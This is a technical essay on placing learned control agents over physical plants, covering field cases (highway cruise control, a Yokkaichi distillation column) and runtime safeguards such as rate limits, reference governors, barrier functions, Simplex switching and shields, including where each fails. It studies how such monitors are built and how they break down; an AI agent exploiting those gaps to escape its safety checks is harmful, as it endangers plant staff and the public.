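Any deviation dies away if the gains stay fixed at either $K_p = 2.5$ and $K_i = 2.4$ or $K_p = 0.1$ and $K_i = 0.05$. But if the agent alternates between the two pairs at every step, the deviation grows to about two and a half times its size every two steps. An agent that tunes gains therefore needs a limit on how often it changes them, so that the loop can settle between changes.

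A correction acts on the loop like an extra disturbance. If the agent can shift the water temperature by up to 1 °C a minute, the lowest temperature the invented chiller can reach drops from 3 to 1 °C, and at 1.5 °C a minute the water can reach freezing. This interface is one of the easier ones to analyse because designers can calculate these limits in advance by adding the largest permitted correction to the disturbances they already allow for. It is also rather limited, because an integral term gradually cancels any steady correction, so the agent can only affect how the loop responds to changes. That suits an agent that knows about a coming disturbance, such as a cold front, before the loop's sensor detects it.

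With direct actuation, the term $g(r - x)$ disappears and only the agent can bring the temperature back to its target. The difference is greatest when the agent crashes. If the agent was sending setpoints, the loop keeps the water at the last one. An agent that drives the compressor leaves it at a fixed output, and in the worst case the water cools from 5 °C to freezing in five minutes. A trip should still stop the compressor in time, but its demand rate increases. Some researchers accept this trade-off, including those who replaced low-level loops in fusion devices with learned policies.

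### From acceleration to cruise control settings

On a crowded highway, cars often stop and start again for no visible reason. One driver brakes, the next brakes harder, and the disturbance travels backward through traffic as a stop-and-go wave, which wastes fuel. A car that leaves a larger gap can slow down gently and weaken the wave for everyone behind it. The CIRCLES project, a consortium that includes the University of California, Berkeley and Vanderbilt University, trained agents to do this. In November 2022 it tested one on 100 Nissan Rogues on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The agent controlled only speed and following distance, and recruited drivers steered.

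*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of agent that the project developed. The first commanded the car's acceleration, from −3 to 1.5 m/s², and a hand-written failsafe could override its commands. Its inputs included the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead, the gap between them, and a central traffic server's target speeds for the next kilometre. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained such an agent in a one-lane simulation that replayed recorded drives from I-24. When 4% of the simulated cars used it, fuel savings exceeded 15% on recordings with many traffic waves.

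The second agent changed two settings that any driver can change on the car's adaptive cruise control (ACC), a factory system that holds a chosen speed but slows down to keep a chosen distance from the car ahead. The settings were the maximum speed and the following gap. The dashboard shows the gap as one, two or three bars, which correspond to about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds of travel, or about 35, 44 or 58 metres at 65 mph. After drivers gave feedback, the team also limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second, and always to between 20 and 73 mph.

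A typical ACC system calculates one acceleration for reaching the speed setting and another for keeping the gap, and then applies the lower of the two:

$$a = \min\big\{\,a_{\text{speed}}(v_{\text{set}}),\ a_{\text{gap}}(h_{\text{set}})\,\big\}.$$

Here $v_{\text{set}}$ and $h_{\text{set}}$ are the speed and gap settings. Plants use the same selector logic to enforce limits. The gap controller can still slow the car, whatever speed the agent requests. An agent that commands acceleration has no such layer beneath it unless the designers add one.

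The team switched from acceleration commands to ACC settings largely for practical reasons. Only a few of the available cars could accept acceleration commands, while the team could control nearly 100 through their ACC settings. The switch also let the manufacturer's safety behaviour protect the people in the car. To support as many types of vehicle as possible, the team removed the distance to the car ahead from the agent's inputs, leaving only whether there was a car within about 80 metres. The cruise control still measured the distance and acted on it. This made the division of work between the two layers unusually clear, because the agent did not know the gap and so could not be responsible for keeping it safe.

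ACC is a regulating loop, however, not a safety function. It keeps the car from closing in on the one ahead under ordinary braking, but the driver is still responsible for emergencies. It also doesn't prevent the car from driving too slowly. In simulated free-flowing traffic, one of the team's two networks reduced average speed by 28–34%, which could endanger the cars behind on a real highway. The team addressed this in the agent, using this network only below 60 mph and a different one above.

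In each car, an embedded computer ran the agent, and a custom circuit board converted the agent's output into voltages that changed the ACC settings. The equipment also had access to the car's internal network, so the claim that the agent could change only two settings depends partly on how the team programmed the equipment.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that working through ACC gives less control over the car in theory. They also had to train the agent on an approximate model of the cruise control, and a delay in the real system's response was one of the first problems they noticed on the road. Even so, their simulations don't show a large loss. They report a 23% gain in fuel economy across all traffic for both the last acceleration-based version and the deployed ACC-based one. The two versions also had different inputs and rewards, so these results don't isolate the effect of the interface.

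Many of the faults during the test week occurred in the layers above the cruise control. On Monday, when five cars ran the agent, the traffic server's speed plan supplied only default values, and the speed setting defaulted to 59 mph when a car came to a full stop. A request for 59 mph in a stationary queue would be alarming from an agent that drives the car directly, but with ACC the gap controller should hold the car back. More than 80 cars ran the agent on Wednesday and Thursday. The server went offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday. All 100 cars ran the agent on Friday.

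In a simulation of congested traffic based on I-24 data, putting the agent in 4% of the cars raised fuel economy by 9.1%. The benefit depended heavily on the traffic. In simulated traffic with strong traffic waves, fuel economy rose from 37.9 miles per gallon to 46.0 or 49.2, depending on how the server planned the target speeds. At a bottleneck it rose only from 33.6 to 34.6, and in free-flowing traffic it did not change.

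The road test produced no comparable percentage because nobody knows how traffic would have moved on those mornings without the test cars, and conditions varied too much to use one day as the baseline for another. Jang and colleagues instead used 276 roadside cameras along 4.2 miles of highway to compare vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active test car. Vehicles close behind a test car varied less in speed and burned less fuel per second. In a sample of slower traffic from Friday, the spread of speeds and accelerations (the determinant of their covariance matrix) was 10.2 within 300 metres of a test car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 metres.

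These results fit the idea that the test cars weakened the waves. The fuel figures are harder to interpret, because vehicles near the test cars also drove more slowly. A slower vehicle usually burns less fuel per second, but not necessarily less per mile.

### Sending only time gaps

*Cooperative Cruising* (Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an agent even less authority. The agent runs outside the cars. It receives the speed and density of traffic on each stretch of road leading up to a merge and sends the automated cars there a desired time gap. Each car's ACC then adjusts its following distance. The agent can lengthen the gap beyond the default but cannot shorten it.

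A simple calculation explains why the gap is a useful thing to command. If every car in a lane travels at speed $v$ with a time gap $h$, and each car takes up a length $\ell$ including the space it leaves at a standstill, the flow of cars past a point is

$$q = \frac{v}{hv + \ell}.$$

At 30 m/s (67 mph) and with $\ell = 7$ metres, lengthening the gap from 1.2 to 2.0 seconds reduces the flow from about 2,500 to 1,600 cars an hour. The thinner traffic leaves room for cars to change lanes or merge. In the analysis by Veksler and colleagues, a constant, lower speed limit thins the traffic further down the road only temporarily, whereas a constant time gap does so for as long as it applies.

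The one-sided range also simplifies the safety argument, because no command from the agent can make a car follow more closely than its default setting. A faulty agent could still waste road space and cause a jam. The CIRCLES agent, by contrast, could select the shortest factory gap. For both agents, the safety argument leaves out some hazards. A longer gap encourages other drivers to cut in, and a car that suddenly has to lengthen its gap may brake in front of the traffic behind it.

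So far the evidence comes only from simulation. In hundreds of runs on a model of a 2 km stretch of I-24, the system improved traffic flow compared with human-like driving. Veksler and colleagues had no crashes in their experiments, but this doesn't tell us much about real cars, because they modelled the automated cars with an adjustable formula for human driving that has collision avoidance built in, rather than with the software of an actual ACC system. They also designed a much simpler controller, which sends one fixed gap whenever cars approach on the merging road. Comparing the agent with a rule like this is a good way to check whether the task needs learning.

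### Direct control of two valves

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, made the opposite choice. The plant, owned by JSR and later by ENEOS Materials, produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Two valves affect both the liquid level in the column and how much waste heat the column can use. Staff had tried to automate these valves with PID loops and more advanced control, but neither could handle sudden weather changes, so operators set the valves by hand.

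In January and February 2022, an agent set both valves directly for 35 consecutive days. It used Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. No automatic loop had been able to do this job, so the agent did not replace one. The usual objection to letting an agent set valves directly is therefore weaker here than in a plant whose loops work well.

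The agent gained control of the valves in stages. Yokogawa built a simulator from the plant's design information, trained the agent on it, and then checked the agent against past and live operating data. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, which includes an interview with the plant's staff, operators typed the agent's proposed valve settings into the control system themselves before the agent took over the valves.

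The plant kept its existing interlocks and other safety functions. Its control system, Yokogawa's CENTUM VP, worked alongside emergency shut-off devices and fire protection systems, and the two companies planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. These protections did not rely on a regulating loop for the two valves. Yokogawa says the result has the "same safety as conventional systems", but its published accounts omit the trip limits, the permitted range and speed of valve movements, how staff or software would detect a malfunction, and how independent the shut-off devices were of the control system. The accounts show that there were protections and a fallback, but not that every hazard the agent could create had its own protection.

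The fallback was to stop the agent and return to normal operation, in which a person set these valves by hand. This backup works only if someone knows when to use it. During the 35 days, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the agent, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. An operator in that position cannot easily tell a clever move from a fault. The backup also depends on people who still know how to set the valves by hand, and the plant's owner named the retirement of experienced staff as one of its industry's challenges.

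ENEOS Materials formally adopted the agent after nearly a year of operation. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control and remained stable as the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C over the year. The saving is large, but it comes from one column and a comparison with manual operation, so it doesn't show that direct actuation would outperform an agent that sends setpoints to a good control loop.

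Yokogawa's two accounts also differ on how well the agent worked after changes to the plant. In the 2023 announcement, Yokogawa cites as evidence of robustness that the same model stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. On the interview page, it describes a new, more stable version that went into service in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but anyone relying on an agent after modifying a plant would need to know what changed and whether the agent was retrained.

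The technology has since spread beyond Yokkaichi. In October 2025, Yokogawa announced that it and the oil company Aramco had commissioned several agents at a large gas facility. Yokogawa then made AI control a standard function of its main control system, in a version that went on sale on 19 November 2026, according to its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that the agent runs as a block inside the controller that runs the regulating loops, and that operators monitor it as they would a PID loop.

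Running the agent in the same controller as the PID loops would be convenient for operators, but a fault in that controller could stop both the agent and the loops that might have replaced it. The trips would then need their own hardware. The valves at Yokkaichi had no working PID loop, but plant owners will also be able to use the function on valves that a loop already controls well. Handing those valves to an agent would remove a working layer of control.

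## Limiting and checking commands before they take effect

Designers can place ordinary software between the agent and the controllers below it to change or refuse any command before equipment moves. The most common check is a fixed range for each setpoint. This helps, but an agent that stays within the range can still drive some loops past a trip limit.

### Safe setpoints in an unsafe order

Suppose an agent may choose any pressure target from 60 to 80, in some suitable unit, and a trip stops the plant at 100. The regulating loop is of second order, so the pressure behaves like a weight on a spring: it overshoots a new target, swings back and gradually settles. The damping ratio $\zeta$ describes how quickly the swings die away, and here it is 0.2. From rest, the pressure overshoots by a fraction

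$$q = \exp\!\left(\frac{-\pi\zeta}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\right) = 0.5266$$

of its distance from the target, or 52.7%. A step from 60 to 80 therefore peaks at 90.5. A technician who tries the largest permitted step would see a comfortable margin below the trip.

If the agent returns the setpoint to 60 just as the pressure peaks, the pressure is 30.5 above its new target instead of 20, so it swings down to 43.9. If the agent then raises the setpoint to 80 again, the next peak is 99.0. The one after that would be 101.3, so the plant trips even though every setpoint was in the permitted range.

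To find the worst case, let $c = 70$ be the centre of the range, $A = 10$ its half-width and $D_n$ the distance of the pressure from the centre at the $n$th turning point. The pressure then heads for a setpoint on the other side of the centre, a distance $A + D_n$ away, and overshoots by a fraction $q$ of that distance:

$$D_{n+1} = A + q\,(A + D_n).$$

The distances settle where $D_{n+1} = D_n$, so the peaks approach

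$$c + A\,\frac{1+q}{1-q} = 70 + 10 \times 3.22 = 102.2.$$

If the plant starts at rest, no sequence of setpoints in the range does worse than switching at the turning points, because each swing then adds to the next. An agent that simply lowers the setpoint when the pressure is above 70 and raises it when the pressure is below 70 produces roughly this pattern by accident if its commands take effect a quarter of an oscillation late.

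Narrowing the range to 61–79 would bring the worst peak down to 99.0, which leaves little margin. Limiting how fast the setpoint moves works much better. If the setpoint changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of time, the pressure $y$ stays close to the moving setpoint $v$:

$$|y(t) - v(t)| \le \rho \int_0^\infty |1 - s(t')|\,dt',$$

where $s$ is the loop's response to a step of size one. For this loop the integral equals 0.52 oscillation periods. If the setpoint needs at least one full period to travel from 60 to 80, the pressure stays within 10.4 of it and never exceeds 90.4.

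Making the agent wait longer between commands also works. Suppose it may jump anywhere in the range but must then wait at least one full oscillation period. The most damaging time to reverse in that case is after three half-swings, when a fraction $q^3$, or 15%, of the original gap remains. The worst peak is $80 + 20q/(1-q^3) = 92.3$. Skogestad's rule of thumb, that the upper layer should be at least four times slower than the lower one, is stricter. It implies a wait of about three oscillation periods, which is four time constants of this loop's decay.

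### What each check depends on

More elaborate checks use a prediction of the plant's behaviour, which lets them permit more commands but gives them new ways to fail.

| Check | Does it need a plant model? | What the guarantee rests on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp and rate limit | Only to choose the numbers | The loop's worst response to any permitted sequence | Bad combinations of settings; a slow retreat from danger |
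| Reference governor | Yes, including the existing loops | The last accepted setpoint stays safe if nobody changes it | An unexpected disturbance makes that setpoint unsafe |
| Action mask | Yes, to predict the result of each option | Correct predictions and at least one safe option | No option left; danger beyond the forecast |
| Projection | Yes, with bounds on disturbances | A set of states from which a safe command always exists | Wrong bounds; no feasible command |
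| Control barrier function | Yes, including the limits of the equipment | A feasible command at every state in the safe set | Conflicting limits; checks too far apart in time |
| Simplex | Yes, to decide when to switch | A trusted backup controller that takes over in time | Late switching; chattering |
| Black-box Simplex | Yes, and fast enough to run during operation | A stored plan that has already passed a check | A wrong model invalidates the stored plan |
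| Neural Simplex | Yes | The same backup and switching rule as Simplex | The same failures as Simplex |

A clamp replaces a value outside the range with the nearest value inside it. Combined with a rate limit, it takes one line of code:

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + \operatorname{clip}\big(\operatorname{clip}(r_t,\ r_{\min},\ r_{\max}) - v_{t-1},\ -\delta,\ \delta\big).$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's request, $v_t$ is the setpoint that reaches the loop, $\delta$ is the largest change per step, and "clip" forces its first argument to lie between the other two. The code runs without a model, but an engineer needs the loop's measured response to choose $\delta$. The main drawback is that the limit also slows moves toward safety. For example, if the water in a chiller is close to freezing, the setpoint should rise quickly. Designers can permit faster moves in the safe direction, but they then have to repeat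 the resonance calculation.

The code that checks commands should not run only on the agent's computer, because one fault there could disable both the agent and the checks. Google's engineers had each command from their data-centre agent checked twice, the second time by the local control system.

### Reference governors

A reference governor moves the setpoint towards the agent's request, but only as far as its prediction says is safe:

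$$v_t = v_{t-1} + \kappa_t\,(r_t - v_{t-1}), \qquad 0 \le \kappa_t \le 1.$$

At each step, the reference governor picks the largest $\kappa_t$ for which the pair $(x_t, v_t)$ belongs to the maximal admissible set. *A Reference Governor for Overshoot Mitigation of Tracking Control Systems* (2020) defines this as the set of all pairs of a state and a setpoint for which the plant's outputs will always stay within their limits if the setpoint is held constant. When $\kappa_t = 1$, the governor applies the agent's requested setpoint, and when $\kappa_t = 0$, it keeps the old one.

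In the resonance example, a governor with a pressure limit of 95 acts well before the trip. It allows the first step to 80, which peaks at 90.5. When the agent requests 80 again from the low point of 43.9, a full step would peak at 99.0, so the governor moves the command only 87% of the way, to 77.4, and the pressure peaks at 95. A clamp strict enough to keep the peak at 95 would have restricted the agent all the time.

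The proof is again by induction. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) explains that if the governor finds no acceptable move, it keeps the old setpoint, which continues a path that has already passed the test. This suits a supervisory agent particularly well because, if the agent or the network fails, the regulating loop stays at a setpoint that has passed the governor's test for indefinite use.

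*Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems* (2025), which applies a governor to equipment that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, notes that describing the set exactly takes infinitely many inequalities, because every future moment must be tested. The usual solution is to require the final resting value to lie slightly inside the limits. Under mild conditions, a finite number of inequalities is then enough, and a computer can work them out in advance.

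The governor needs a stable loop beneath it, a good model of the plant and loop together, and an estimate of the current state. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* relaxes the need for a state estimate by using recent measurements, but it needs a reliable bound on its prediction errors. If a disturbance is larger than the designers assumed, even the old setpoint may become unsafe. In that case the governor has no safe setpoint to apply, and protection depends on the trip.

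### Masking and projection

An action mask removes unsafe options before the agent chooses. Luo and colleagues used one to discard candidate actions with predicted violations. Masks suit short lists of options, such as how many chillers to run.

For continuous quantities, a projection replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, solve this problem at every step:

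$$u = \arg\min_{u' \in U} \|u' - u_{\text{agent}}\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad Ax + Bu' + Ew \in X_{\text{safe}} \ \text{ for every } w \in W.$$

The matrices $A$, $B$ and $E$ form a linear model of the plant, $U$ contains the commands that the equipment can carry out, and $W$ contains the possible disturbances. To find $X_{\text{safe}}$, the software starts with the set of forbidden states. It adds every state from which some disturbance can force the plant into that set whatever the controller does, then repeats the step with the enlarged set. The states that are never added make up $X_{\text{safe}}$, and from each of them at least one command keeps the plant safe. In practice the software stops after a finite number of rounds, so it may count a state as safe even though disturbances can eventually force the plant from there into a forbidden state.

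The invented chiller shows how projection differs from a governor. To keep the water at 3 °C or above a minute later, the setpoint must satisfy $r \ge 8 - x$. At a water temperature of 7 °C, the agent may therefore request 1 °C, which cools the water faster than the fixed minimum of 5 °C would allow. But the check ensures safety only for the next minute. If the network then fails, the loop keeps cooling toward 1 °C, and under the worst disturbances the water reaches freezing point in three minutes. A governor would have blocked this setpoint because it is not safe to hold. A designer who uses projection on setpoints should add a timer that restores a safe value when new commands stop arriving.

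The bounds on disturbances matter just as much. Li and colleagues demonstrated their method in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, where the car could accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s². They assumed that the car ahead would never accelerate or brake at more than 1.5 m/s², a figure from a standard test cycle for city driving. Cars brake several times harder in an emergency stop, so the guarantee does not cover emergency stops, when drivers would most want it.

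### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h(x)$ measures how much room is left before a limit: it is positive inside the safe set and zero on the boundary. The filter lets the plant approach the boundary, but ever more slowly as the room runs out:

$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the agent's request. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the idea with a vehicle heading for a wall. If the vehicle is $d$ metres away, moves at $v$ m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, so a suitable barrier function is $h = 2d - v^2$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the condition limits the acceleration $u$ to

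$$u \le \frac{2d - v^2}{2v} - 1.$$

At 2 m/s, the vehicle may accelerate at 0.5 m/s² when it is 5 metres from the wall. At 2.5 metres it must brake at 0.75 m/s², and at 2 metres it must brake fully. A larger $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly.

This works because $h$ includes the stopping distance. If a designer used the distance alone, $h = d$, its rate of change would be $-v$, which does not contain the acceleration, so no choice of acceleration could satisfy the condition at that instant. Extensions of the method handle such cases. Several barriers can also conflict, for instance when one requires more cooling and another requires less. Hobbs and colleagues advise designers to provide a backup controller for when no command satisfies all the conditions. Timing also needs care, because the condition applies continuously but a computer checks it only at intervals.

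The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory, uses this kind of filter to let outside users run code on its robots over the internet. Checking every program in advance would take the staff too long, so the filter treats each program as a black box and changes its commands only when robots might collide. The robots have simple dynamics, so the laboratory can work out the safe set beforehand. This is much harder for a chemical plant with hundreds of interacting variables.

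### Switching to a backup controller

In May 2016, the student pilot of an F-16 fighter jet lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

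Hobbs and colleagues present Auto GCAS as an example of the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches control from an unverified main controller to a simpler, trusted backup. The main controller can be a person or a neural network. The decision rule is

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{agent}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{agent}}) \in C_S, \\ u_{\text{backup}}(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

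where $F$ predicts the next state and $C_S$ contains the states from which the backup can keep the plant within its limits. The agent's command passes only if the backup could still rescue the plant one step later. If the command fails the test, the plant is still in $C_S$ and the backup takes over. Designers can calculate $C_S$ in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup from the predicted state and see whether it reaches safety.

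Auto GCAS continually simulates its own recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and compares the predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It starts the manoeuvre when that path would come too close to the ground. To decide how late it should act, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

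Acting so late leaves little room for error, but acting early risks false pull-ups, and one pilot told researchers that a single one would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The system's requirements put avoiding harm and avoiding interference ahead of preventing collisions. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave the aircraft without this protection in those conditions.

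Switching to the backup controller has two characteristic faults, the first of which is switching too late. The simulated rover in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) needs 20 cm to brake from its top speed of 0.8 m/s and must stop at least 20 cm from any obstacle. An obstacle can also protrude by up to 1 cm into the blind spot between two neighbouring distance sensors, so the backup must take control by the time the rover is 41 cm away. If the monitor reacts one time step (0.1 seconds) late at top speed, the rover travels 8 cm of that distance before it starts to brake. Some backups need far more warning. In a simulated artificial pancreas, the backup can only stop the insulin pump in an emergency; it cannot remove insulin that the patient has already received.

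The second fault is chattering, in which control switches repeatedly between the agent and the backup. This can wear out equipment, and in a chiller plant it could break the rule against switching a machine more than once in two hours. Phan and colleagues avoid it by returning control to the agent only when the rover is at least 81 cm from every obstacle. Other systems keep the backup in charge for a fixed time or until a person resets it.

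In a plant, the backup is often the program that the agent replaced, as it was for Luo and colleagues. Their arrangement was less strict than Simplex because the backup might not take over until the agent had broken a constraint. A handover that late limits how long a violation lasts but does not prevent it.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe drones with a separate monitor and backup at every layer, from mission planning and waypoints down to the control loops that keep the aircraft stable. They advise against adding a monitor where a simple controller would be enough, because a monitor adds parts that can fail, requires more testing and gives attackers more openings. The monitor itself also needs to be verified, which is a good reason to keep it simple. Standards already exist for this kind of monitor on unmanned aircraft.

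### Backups that nobody has verified

Ordinary Simplex needs a backup that engineers have proved safe, and such a backup can be hard to find for a complicated machine. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking the backup's plans during operation. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
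2. The backup controller proposes a whole sequence that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe.
3. A decision module simulates the sequence. If the plant stays safe throughout and can safely repeat the last command forever, the module stores the sequence in place of the old one.
4. The module sends the first command of the stored sequence to the plant and removes it from the sequence.

If the new sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the plant follows the rest of the old one. The system is therefore safe even if both controllers are wrong, as long as it starts with a safe sequence and the decision module accepts only safe ones. A module that rejected everything would also be safe, but it would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the main controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and the other two parts work perfectly.

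The test of black-box Simplex used simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks originally made for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass 175 feet apart, which counts as a near collision. Black-box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With four aircraft, the networks alone interfered more than necessary, keeping the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, whereas black-box Simplex let them come as close as 1,600 feet.

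With fifteen aircraft, the minimum separation was 1,500.5 feet. A half-foot margin was enough because the decision module made its predictions with the same model that produced the simulated flights. Real aircraft would also need a margin for wind, sensor errors and mistakes in the model. In a separate test with seven robots, allowing for such uncertainty took the module only about 2 milliseconds per check, but the robots had far simpler dynamics than the aircraft.

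For a supervisory agent, the stored sequence could be a short list of setpoints ending with one the plant can hold indefinitely. Most plants change slowly enough to leave time for simulating the sequence. Getting a model that predicts the plant accurately over the whole sequence is harder.

The neural version by Phan and colleagues keeps a verified backup and retrains the main controller while the backup is in charge. The safety guarantee comes from the switching rule, so it holds whether or not the retraining works. Retraining is meant to make overrides rarer. Their simulated rover needed the backup in 456 of 10,000 runs. They then tested the original and retrained networks without the backup from 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970.

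### A shielded policy on a simulated power grid

A shield is a filter that masks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested one on simulated electricity grids. When a transmission line fails, its power flows through the remaining lines and can overload them in turn. The agent could respond by disconnecting a line or doing nothing. The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and rejected it if any line's predicted loading, measured as a fraction of its thermal limit, was too high.

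Malik trained the policies on a small grid with 14 connection points, then tested them on that grid with forced line failures and on a much larger grid without retraining. The "flat" policy acted directly, while the "hierarchical" one chose among higher-level goals for the grid's layout. Each run lasted up to 200 steps.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Rejections per run |
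|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, line failure | Flat | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Flat with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Flat | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After line failures, the shield tripled the time that the flat policy kept the grid running. But the average peak loading was still 1.14, so the shield did not enforce the limit. This result contradicts Malik's description of safety as a runtime invariant that does not depend on the policy's quality. A failed line can overload other lines before the shield has any command to check, and a one-step forecast misses overloads that build up slowly.

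The fallback may be part of the problem. In the paper's appendix, the shield replaces a rejected action with no action, but the main text describes a search for the nearest safe one. Doing nothing is a poor backup when the grid is already overloaded. The two descriptions also give different thresholds, 0.98 and 1.0, so it is hard to know which version of the shield produced the results.

The hierarchical policy did much better after line failures, but its shield rejected only one action in every four runs, so most of the improvement seems to come from the policy. Testing the hierarchical policy without a shield under these conditions would have settled the question, but Malik reports no such test. On the large grid, every version survived all 200 steps, including the flat policy with no shield. The shield lowered the hierarchical policy's peak loading there from 0.98 to 0.87, which is a useful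 margin but does not show that the shield prevented a collapse.

### Combining runtime checks with other evidence

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose a way to connect such checks to the testing and verification that come before them. They focus mainly on vehicles, drones and robots that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as language models. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no new experiments.

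They use Simplex during operation and combine two kinds of intervention. A shield changes or rejects individual actions that would take the system outside the permitted region. A switch transfers control to a verified backup if the assumptions behind the main controller no longer hold or the shield can no longer keep the system safe. The main controller can be as capable as its designers want, but it controls the equipment only while certain conditions hold, which the monitor checks continuously. These conditions can become stricter as uncertainty grows, before the system breaks any limit.

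The monitor's rules come from formal verification, and testing helps set its numerical thresholds. Zheng and colleagues insist on keeping these two kinds of evidence separate. If an agent failed in tests only when its uncertainty score was above 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 is a sensible precaution, but it proves nothing about untested situations. Some verified properties cannot be monitored because they depend on quantities that no sensor measures or on future events.

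Zheng and colleagues list as one unsolved problem that the software's description of the physical world can be wrong. If a camera system misses a pedestrian, a monitor can apply every rule correctly to a scene that does not include the pedestrian. The same can happen in a chiller plant when a sensor reads 2 °F too high. They suggest that each measurement or judgement should carry a record of its source, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is valid, and that components should report "unknown" when those conditions are not met. A monitor could then restrict the agent when information is missing.

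## Training an agent whose commands can be overridden

When a limit or monitor changes an agent's command, it also changes what the agent can learn from the result. If the agent requests water at 3 °C and the limit logic raises the setpoint to 5 °C, the reward that follows results from the 5 °C setpoint. Which of the two setpoints the training software records affects how the agent later behaves near the limit.

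### Which command to record

Suppose a building needs to store cold water before a hot afternoon. The agent earns 9 points minus the setpoint that reaches the chiller, and the limit logic raises any setpoint below 5 °C to 5 °C. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each reward depend only on the current setpoint, so that the value of a setpoint is its average recorded reward. The agent tries three setpoints:

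| Step | Agent commands | Chiller receives | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 °C | 7 °C | 2 |
| 2 | 3 °C | 5 °C | 4 |
| 3 | 1 °C | 5 °C | 4 |

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe four ways to store such steps. With a penalty of one point per degree of correction, the agent would learn these values:

| What the software stores | 7 °C | 5 °C | 3 °C | 1 °C |
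|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded setpoint | 2 | – | 4 | 4 |
| Commanded setpoint, minus a penalty | 2 | – | 2 | 0 |
| Executed setpoint | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| Executed setpoint, and commanded setpoint minus a penalty | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

If the software stores only the agent's command, 1 °C looks as good as 3 °C and better than 7 °C. This ranking is accurate while the limit is in force, but training does not discourage the agent from requesting 1 °C. If someone later relaxes the limit, the agent's next request could freeze the chiller.

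Storing the executed setpoint gives 5 °C its correct value but leaves no record of the attempts at 3 and 1 °C. An agent that looks values up in a table would now choose 5 °C. A neural network may instead continue the trend and predict 6 points at 3 °C and 8 points at 1 °C. The agent then requests 1 °C, the limit logic raises it to 5 °C, and the software stores another 4 points for that setpoint, so the stored steps never correct the predictions for 3 and 1 °C.

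With the penalty, larger corrections score worse. The agent has still never tried 5 °C, but a parabola through its three values peaks there. Storing both versions also gives 5 °C its full value.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove a general version of this difference in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. If the software records the executed action, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, learns as if there were no overrides and converges to the best policy for the unprotected plant. The proof requires the plant to carry out every action in every state repeatedly, which a hard limit prevents, so in practice the values of blocked commands are guesses, like the network's above. If the software records the command instead, the override becomes part of the plant's behaviour and the agent adapts to it. This works when the override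 depends only on the current state and command.

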